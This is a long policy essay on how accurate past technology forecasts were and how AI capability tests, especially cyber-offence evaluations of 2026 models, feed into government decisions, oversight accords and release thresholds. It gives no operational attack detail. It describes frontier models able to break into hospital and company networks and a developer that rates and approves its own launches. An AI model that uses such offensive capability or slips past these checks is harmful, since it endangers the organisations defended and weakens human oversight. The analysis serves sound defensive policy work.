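The first official check covered the 1971 survey. *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, by Japan's science policy institute, NISTEP, found that 64% of the topics it assessed had come true at least in part after 20 years. But it assessed only 530 of the 644 topics, namely those that experts had expected by 1991 and, apparently, later ones that had already come true. Including later topics only if they had come true raises the rate. If 60 of 100 due topics had come true, adding 20 early successes would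 lift the rate from 60% to 67%.

Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that panels of experts judged around 70% of the topics in the first five surveys to be fully or partially realised. The panels did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say when a topic had been realised, so a technology that arrived 15 years late could count as a success.

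The measured success rate of the forecasts depends heavily on whether topics that only partly came true are counted. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2011) reports that, 20 years after each survey, the share of topics that had fully come true fell from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth, while the share that had partly come true rose from 36% to 58%. The later surveys asked about more distant developments, and more often about widespread use, which is harder to judge than whether a device exists, so the fall doesn't prove that the experts got worse.

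The fifth survey, published in 1992, included a topic about AI that mimics the brain's thought process. Experts expected this to be realised in 2017, and the panel judged it partially realised by the end of 2009, more than five years early. AI programs had certainly done something of the kind by then, but an official would have learned very little from the verdict about what AI could do.

For other topics, the expected date kept moving later. In 1977 experts expected that by 1993 there would be a way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body. In 1982 they expected it around 2000, and by 1992 they expected it between 2007 and 2011. Each survey put the solution roughly 15 to 20 years away.

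The surveys were also poor at anticipating breakthroughs. In the sixth survey, experts predicted that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015. They answered just before scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Dolly had been born the previous July, so the experts were probably forecasting something that had already happened. Yokoo sees this as a weakness of using the median, which can hide a minority of experts who see a breakthrough coming.

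### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullins, 2012 | 1,055 of 2,279 extracted | Predicted event happened close to the predicted time | Six of eight methods beat random guessing |
| Fye and colleagues, 2013 | 310 in the project's first round | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
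| Kott and Perconti, 2018 | 81 | A working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| STAR 21, checked in 2008 | The study's predictions for the Army | "Right on target" | About 25% |
| Japan, surveys 1–5, after 20 years | Hundreds of topics per survey | Fully or partly true, at any date | 64–84% (10–28% fully true) |
| Japan, surveys 5–7 | 1,596 | Fully or partly true, at any date | About 70% |

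The last row comes from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023). From the fifth survey, it includes only topics that an earlier check had marked as unrealised, so even two Japanese figures of about 70% don't measure quite the same thing.

The 14% from Fye and colleagues and the 76% from Kott and Perconti can't be meaningfully averaged, because the two studies used different criteria for a correct forecast. Suppose a forecast made in 2000 said a technology would arrive in 2020. If it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right, but Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because the technology came before 2014. If it arrived in 2024, the verdicts would be reversed.

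The scoring rule can change the result even when everyone agrees on the facts. In a hypothetical set of 100 forecasts, 20 are too vague to check, 28 come true on time, 20 come true at the wrong time, 16 come partly true and 16 fail. A strict scorer who drops the vague forecasts counts only those that came true on time, which gives 28 out of 80, or 35%. A lenient scorer also counts those that came true at the wrong time or only in part, which gives 64 out of 80, or 80%. An official who regards vague forecasts as useless would keep them in the total and count only 28% of the 100 as useful.

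Vague forecasts are common. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Long-range forecasts also rarely state probabilities, so a 50% success rate could come from a well-calibrated forecaster who was unsure about everything or from a badly overconfident one. Most studies have no simple baseline to show how many of the questions were easy.

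The surviving documents are also a biased sample. People remember and reprint good predictions, and some official forecasts stay secret. Kott and Perconti excluded nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, along with any technology too sensitive to check from public sources. Their 76% figure therefore doesn't cover forecasts of the weapons whose risks most resemble those people now worry about with AI. Japan's surveys are the best protected against this bias because the government published the full list of topics long before anyone knew which would come true.

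### The Soviet bomb

In July 1948 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The estimate gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which this was "remotely possible". The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, ten months before that earliest date. Under Fye and colleagues' fairly forgiving rule, the mid-1953 forecast, made five years ahead, would have counted as correct only if the test had taken place between the start of 1952 and the end of 1954.

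On 3 September 1949, an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test. On 20 September, while government scientists were studying the debris, CIA analysts wrote a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the test three days later, as Burr recounts in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. According to the CIA's history, the projection last appeared on 24 August, before the test, but an archival copy of the paper is dated 20 September, which supports Burr's account.

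Much of the error came from missing data, because Soviet security was exceptionally tight, but the analysts also made poor use of the evidence they had. Burr reports that they failed to consider details CIA agents had learned about East Germany's production of distilled calcium, which the Soviet Union needed to make uranium metal. Eight weeks before the test, the July 1949 estimate (copy held by the National Security Archive) mentioned signs that the Soviet Union had completed a plant for extracting plutonium, but suggested that the evidence might be misleading or that the plant might have been built before there was anything to extract.

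The estimates came with warnings. The CIA's history quotes an early estimate that described its own ten-year projection as "at best educated guesswork". The caveat was honest, but it didn't tell military planners how likely a bomb was before 1950, and the estimated date was easier to remember than the warning about it.

Spies also helped the Soviet Union by obtaining an American bomb design. The first Soviet bomb closely copied it, so Soviet scientists could skip some of the work that had taken the Americans a long time. Forecasters who assume that a rival must discover everything independently will probably overestimate how long it needs to catch up.

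### The missile gap

Less than ten years later, American estimates were wrong in the other direction. In 1958 intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in service by 1961 or 1962. The prospect of a "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election, and John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the country fall behind. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had only a handful, and the United States was well ahead.

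The analysts again lacked data, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. They relied instead on an assumption about growth. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile and had enough factories to build hundreds, so they worked out how many it could build if it tried and used that number as their forecast. But it made little effort to build them, because its first missile was cumbersome and its leaders preferred to wait for better ones.

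Incentives made the error worse. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about production to look stronger, and Kennedy's party wanted to win an election. Eisenhower had secret evidence that cast doubt on the gap but couldn't publish it without revealing its source.

Better measurement, rather than a better forecasting method, settled the argument. From August 1960, American satellites photographed far more of the Soviet Union than the planes had, and analysts could count launch sites. The 1949 error had also been corrected by a physical measurement, in that case of radioactive debris in the air.

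### Solar power

Official forecasts of solar power were too low even though the data were public. The International Energy Agency, which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, publishes scenarios for the world's energy supply every year. In the 2000s and early 2010s, its main scenario repeatedly projected that annual solar installations would stay roughly flat or grow slowly. Installations kept rising much faster, and each new edition started from a higher level but again projected little or no growth.

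A country that installs 10 gigawatts of solar panels this year will add another 100 over the next ten years if annual installations stay constant, or about 440 if they double every three years.

The agency fairly describes its scenarios as showing where stated policies would lead, not as forecasts, but governments and investors still used them to plan. This distinction also doesn't explain why the scenarios so often erred in the same direction. They gave too little weight to a feedback loop in which cheaper panels increased sales, and greater production made panels cheaper still.

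Japan's Delphi experts, by contrast, were too optimistic about one kind of solar panel. In 1987 they expected large panels of amorphous silicon, a cheap thin-film material, to convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1998. In 1992 they moved the date to 2004, and by 2009 it still hadn't happened. Most of the world's solar boom used a different form of silicon, so an official who followed only amorphous silicon would have concluded that solar power was a disappointment.

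### Two early verdicts on AI

Governments commissioned expert reviews of AI long before the International AI Safety Report. In 1964, American agencies funding machine translation research set up a committee, ALPAC, to assess it. After a demonstration in 1954, some researchers had expected useful translation within about five years. ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It found no shortage of human translators and saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system.

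ALPAC's assessment of the technology in 1966 was sound, and it corrected a false alarm. ALPAC also recommended support for basic research on language and for computer tools to help translators. Funders paid more attention to the negative findings, and American spending on machine translation collapsed and stayed low for more than a decade.

The committee measured the government's existing demand for translation, which left out whatever people would translate if translation were nearly free. It also had no data on how fast the technology could improve with much larger computers and collections of text. Even so, the US Air Force was using a machine translation system for Russian by 1970, and a Canadian system was translating weather forecasts by the end of that decade. Both did narrow jobs for which rough or repetitive language was good enough.

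Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI. In his 1973 report, Lighthill argued that programs which did well on toy problems failed on realistic ones because of a "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten options at each step faces 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and 10²⁰ after twenty, which was too many for any computer of the time to search.

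The 1973 Lighthill report was right that combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of options a program has to search, was a real obstacle. Much of the AI of the 1970s never overcame it. But the report contributed to deep cuts that left serious AI research at only a few British universities. In 1983 the government launched a large new computing programme, partly because it feared Japanese competition in AI. Later systems dealt with the explosion by learning from data which options were worth exploring, which required computing power that hardly anyone in 1973 expected.

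Both reviews made reasonable short-term forecasts. Machine translation didn't become a tool for the general public until decades after ALPAC, and more money in 1966 might have been wasted. Their mistake was to treat a correct finding that a method had stalled as evidence about the whole field's long-term prospects. Incentives encouraged this mistake, because a funding body can cite an accurate list of present failures as a respectable reason to save money.

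### An agency that publishes its errors

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, regularly compares projections from past editions of its *Annual Energy Outlook* with what happened. These reviews cover quantities such as energy consumption, production and prices, and report how large the errors were and how often the projections were too high.

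Suppose the EIA projected gas use of 110 units for one year and 90 for the next, and actual use was 100 in both. The average absolute error is 10%, but the average signed error is zero because the two errors cancel out. If the EIA had projected 110 for both years, both averages would be 10%, because both projections were too high. An agency has to report both measures to show how large its errors are and whether they tend to go in the same direction.

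The reviews have shown much larger errors for oil and gas prices than for total energy use, so readers know which projections to distrust. The reviews don't separate every cause of error, though. The main projections assume that current laws stay in place, so a new law can make them wrong even if the model behind them is good. BLS's reviews of its job projections add a useful comparison with a naive forecast.

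Few agencies that forecast new technologies do anything similar. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) called for the US military to forecast continuously, document its methods and learn from its mistakes. The National Academies' *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026) found that the Army used a vast number of methods for thinking about the future, but that virtually none gave results precise enough to guide research.

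### What carries over to AI

AI changes faster than most older technologies, so the finding that forecasts up to ten years ahead are more reliable than longer ones doesn't carry over directly in calendar years. If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, they double almost four times in 18 months. A technology that doubles every two years, as computer chips did for decades, would take nearly eight years to change as much. An 18-month AI forecast may therefore be as difficult as an eight-year forecast about chips.

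Officials also can't safely assume that errors will be equally common in both directions. Fye and colleagues' forecasts covered many technologies, some of which arrived early and some late. Forecasts about one fast-moving technology can all be wrong in the same direction, as most recent forecasts of AI's test performance have been. Numerical trends are still worth using, but the solar scenarios and AISI's doubling times show that officials also have to check whether the growth rate is rising.

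Computing forecasts were relatively accurate, and experts in the 1990s could see that computers would keep getting faster and cheaper. But STAR 21 still missed what people would do with computers once they were connected. Forecasts of training compute may similarly turn out better than forecasts of what attackers will do with the resulting models.

The Soviet bomb of 1949 and Dolly the sheep are closer precedents for AI. Both existed before outside experts thought they were possible, because the people who made them had kept quiet. AI companies also have models that officials haven't tested. Rivals may catch up quickly, as the Soviet Union did in 1949, because they can copy, distil or steal what the leader has built.

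Satellites could count missile sites, but they can't show what an AI model is able to do. A government can check whether a company has built a large data centre without knowing whether the model trained there can attack a hospital. However, testers with access to a model can run it thousands of times, whereas American analysts in 1949 couldn't examine a Soviet bomb at all.

Many officials seem to want this kind of direct evidence more than they want better forecasts. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016) draws on interviews with staff at 11 US agencies and offices, including the EIA and the CIA. The staff saw a greater need for tools that track and summarise new technology than for tools that predict it. Some technologies were already developing too fast for their analysts to keep up.

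## From measurement to decision

Officials who prefer to track a technology rather than forecast it still have to decide how to respond to what they find. A measurement is relevant to a decision if its possible results would lead to different actions, early enough for those actions to matter. If an agency will send hospitals the same advice whether or not a test shows that a model can break into their networks, the test may be good science, but it can't affect the advice. Governments have issued warnings within days or weeks of some recent results, but few of their rules specify what should happen when a model reaches a given score.

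### When a test should change a decision

Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding whether a forecast justifies precautions, called the cost–loss model:

act if p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the avoidable loss (the damage that acting would prevent if the danger is real) and C is the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile if p is greater than C/L. If securing a group of hospitals costs £20 million and would prevent £100 million of damage, the threshold for p is 20%.

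Suppose an agency believes 10% of new models can break into these hospitals. It has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, so the test flags 80 dangerous models and 180 safe ones. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is 80/260, or 31%. Of the 740 models the test clears, 20 are dangerous, or about 3%.

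| Cost of acting, as a share of the avoidable loss | Before the test (10%) | If the test flags the model (31%) | If the test clears it (3%) | Does the test change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Act | Act | Act | No |
| 20% | Don't act | Act | Don't act | Yes |
| 40% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | No |

The same arithmetic shows how much the test is worth. If acting costs £20 million, an agency without a test should do nothing and expect to lose £10 million per model. With the test, it spends £20 million on each of the 26% of models that are flagged and loses £100 million on each of the 2% that are dangerous but cleared. That averages £7.2 million per model, so the agency should pay up to £2.8 million for each test.

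A delay can make the test useless. If half the damage happens before the result arrives, the avoidable loss falls to £50 million and the threshold rises to 40%, so a flag no longer justifies spending £20 million, although the test is as accurate as before.

If a second test with the same error rates also flags the model, the probability rises to 64%, which would justify acting even at 40% of the loss. This assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes, which would not be true of tests run on two practice networks with the same configuration error.

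Agencies rarely know their tests' error rates, because missed capabilities are hard to discover. They can still work out how probable it must be that a model has a capability to justify an action, and whether any plausible test result would raise the probability to that level.

### The response to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of five of the largest US banks to warn them about it, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met the main Canadian lenders three days later.

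This quick response relied on the developer's own tests. Anthropic had privately briefed senior federal officials before the announcement, and AISI had not yet published its evaluation. Anthropic also made the decision that gave defenders the most time, which was to restrict the model's release.

The bank meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The article proposes that regulators decide in advance what would justify such a meeting. The conditions would include a credible assessment that a model is far better than earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws, and evidence that it has found or exploited flaws in software the banks use. Attendees would get a written summary to pass to their boards.

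Agencies have reasons to avoid written records, because opposing lawyers can obtain them and they limit what regulators can do next time. But the proposal would be an improvement. The head of JPMorgan couldn't attend, and the flaws Mythos found were in software that hospitals and energy companies also use.

In Britain, ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote to business leaders on 15 April. Their letter, *AI cyber threats*, cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme and sign up for NCSC's free warning service. They also gave AISI's shorter doubling time, four months instead of eight, some weeks before AISI published an article on it.

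The ministers acknowledged that businesses should take the same precautions against ordinary attacks. Most were cheap enough to be worth taking before anybody tested Mythos, so the result affected the urgency of the advice but not its content. The letter left out AISI's caveat that its practice networks had no active defenders. This did little harm, because the advice was mainly useful to weakly defended businesses, and the result applied to them.

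A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to companies that run essential services. Its *Letter to operators of an essential service* describes AISI as finding Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws, whereas the ministers had written "substantially". A board that received both letters could reasonably have been unsure how serious the risk was.

American policy took longer to change. In May the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. An executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), followed on 2 June. It doesn't mention Mythos, but most of it concerns cyber security. The order told agencies to set up a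 clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

The order also created a threshold based on measured capability instead of training compute. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified cyber tests to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Thirty days is long enough for a cyber test like AISI's of GPT-6.2 Astra, which took four days, but too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks.

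Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials and companies settled on the voluntary framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, and that the government kept it private. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the government to publish it, arguing that Congress needed to see it while working on its own AI legislation. Keeping the tests themselves secret is easier to defend, because a published cyber test can end up in training data.

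Ten days after the August meeting, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with cyber abilities close to those of Mythos Preview. A voluntary agreement with American companies could not affect that release. The clearinghouse, which was due in early July, was potentially more useful because patches protect a network whichever model an attacker uses.

### The advice after Zero Energy

NCSC published its advice on the Zero Energy result on 1 December, 18 days after AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. According to KBY Technologies, NCSC warned that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were now likely to be out of date.

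The cost–loss rule shows why a test on a simulated network could make a real organisation's risk analysis out of date. If a hospital would have to spend £1 million to replace an old appointment system, and an attack through that system would cost it £10 million, replacement is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 10%. If the hospital put that chance at 4% in 2025, it was right to keep the system. If cheaper and better attacking models have since raised the chance to 15%, it should now replace the system, even though nothing in the hospital has changed.

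NCSC asked organisations to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet, retire old systems that nobody can maintain and install updates on exposed systems "within hours (rather than days)". fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* notes that only the speed NCSC asks for is new. If both OpenAI models had failed, NCSC would presumably still have recommended updates, but it would have had much less reason to ask for them within hours or to tell everybody to revisit old decisions.

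The advice is harder to use in a calculation. NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise "a proportion" of British company networks, particularly those that don't meet official security standards. "Possible" isn't a term on NCSC's probability yardstick, and "a proportion" could mean 1% of networks or 60%. A hospital with the old appointment system would have to guess whether its own risk was above or below 10%.

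### A lag without a decision

Few, if any, American decisions about Chinese models appear to have depended on CAISI's estimates of how far behind those models are. Even the Commerce Secretary's warning about foreign AI did not depend on the scores.

People can use any estimate of the lag to support the policy they already favour. Supporters of export controls can cite a long lag as proof that the controls work and a short one as proof that they need tightening. An estimate isn't relevant to the choice of policy if it supports the same one whether the lag is two months or eight.

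The lag would help the government set a deadline for repairing critical software. Suppose repairs will take six months from the day an American company restricts a dangerous model. If the lag in cyber capability is eight months, the repairs will be finished two months before attackers can download a comparable model. If it is four months, attackers will have two months to exploit the remaining flaws, and the government should pay for faster work or fix the most important systems first. CAISI's overall lag is the wrong number for this purpose because it also covers mathematics and science.

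### What the rules attach to a result

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate model developers, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can request access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a risk, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

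Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk. No set score triggers these powers, so officials have to judge each case. The Commission says its AI Office will try technical discussions with the company first and use its formal powers if those are not enough. This order makes sense for a disagreement over paperwork, but the discussions could use up much of the lead time if the concern is a model that can attack hospitals.

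Staffing is another limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Britain has roughly the opposite problem, since AISI has experienced testers but no power to demand a model or restrict one.

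The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on the companies to check themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

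It had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to the following deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

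The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline of its own before anyone outside it has checked a single control. The auditors will also be measuring whether controls work, not how capable a model is. A model with excellent controls could still break into a hospital's computer systems once somebody steals a copy.

Developers have their own capability thresholds, which seem to trigger safeguards more often than they stop a release. For example, Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. Constantin reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November while rating it "Critical" for cyber capability.

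As far as outsiders can tell, AISI's test made no difference to that launch. It confirmed a rating that OpenAI had already given, and OpenAI had decided that its safeguards were good enough to go ahead. The test could still have mattered if it had contradicted that rating. But under this arrangement OpenAI sets the threshold, decides whether a model has reached it and decides what to do about it, and it has a lot of money at stake in that last decision.

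### Choosing a method for a decision

The table compares the main methods, along with incident data, which means counts of real attacks and accidents.

| Method | Lead time | Likely direction of error | Cost | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Years for planning, almost none for dangerous capabilities | Too high if read as a forecast of job losses | Low | Which workers may need retraining |
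| Expert judgement | Months to years | Too low on recent AI progress, too high on help for laboratory novices | Low | Which tests to build, how much to spend on defence |
| Training compute | At least two months before a model is ready to test | Misses efficient small models, flags outdated large ones | Very low | Which models to test first |
| Question sets | Available as soon as the model runs | Too high as a guide to practical help | Low to run, higher to write | Whether to run a harder test |
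| Agent tests | Days or weeks before release, and months before open models catch up | Too low with small token budgets, too high if the target has no defenders | About $10,000 per model for short tasks, and months of work to build a range | How fast to patch, whether to delay or restrict a release |
| Uplift trials | Often none, because newer models are out before the results | Too low if the trial is small or participants use AI badly | $1.9 million for the largest laboratory trial | Longer-term controls on laboratories and materials |
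| Incident data | None for the first victims | Too low when attacks go undetected | Low to collect | Where to send help, whether earlier warnings were right |

The cheapest and earliest methods are too imprecise to justify an expensive decision. A compute estimate can justify a $10,000 test, but it would be a poor reason to keep a model off the market.

Agent tests currently offer the best combination of speed and detail for cyber attacks, but biology has no equivalent. Question sets produce early results, which have already been misleading once. Laboratory trials are more relevant, but their results arrive several months late. An official worried about biological weapons therefore has to act on weaker evidence than one worried about hacking, or accept a longer delay.

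### Acting early and crying wolf

In the worked example, 180 of the 260 flagged models are safe, so an agency that acted on every flag would be wrong 69% of the time. It would still do better on average than an agency that never acted. Ministers would be wise to explain this before the first false alarm, because an explanation given afterwards will sound like an excuse.

The case for acting on the first warning is strongest when precautions cost little compared with the possible loss. Updates and backups also protect against ordinary criminals, so the money isn't wasted if the new model turns out to be harmless. Defenders had about four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so an official who waited two months for another evaluation would have lost half of that time. The official estimates of cyber capability had also been too low, which is a reason to take an alarming result seriously.

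False alarms also do harm, often to the people the warning is supposed to protect. Restricting a model keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. A rural hospital with no security specialists might gain more than anyone from a tool that finds its flaws, and the June executive order asks agencies to help such hospitals get access to covered models where appropriate. Installing updates within hours leaves less time to check them, and a faulty update can shut down a hospital's computers as effectively as an attack.

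Repeated warnings also lose their effect. In late September, Martin was still reporting no rise in attacks to match the Five Eyes warning of June. A manager who had paid for overtime all summer might reasonably have been sceptical by then, but AI-assisted attacks began to increase at about that time. If half of all organisations ignore the next warning, it will prevent roughly half as much damage.

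Much of this disagreement goes away once officials consider each action separately. One alarming result is enough to justify patches, backups and a second test. Withdrawing a model from all its users, including defenders, is far more disruptive and should usually wait for a second test of a different kind.

Open-weight models are especially hard to regulate because a recall order from the Commission would do almost nothing about a model already on thousands of private computers. Regulators therefore have to decide before release, when the evidence is weakest. A delay of a few weeks costs the developer some revenue but allows a second test, so it can be worth asking for even when the first test puts the chance that the model is dangerous well below 50%.
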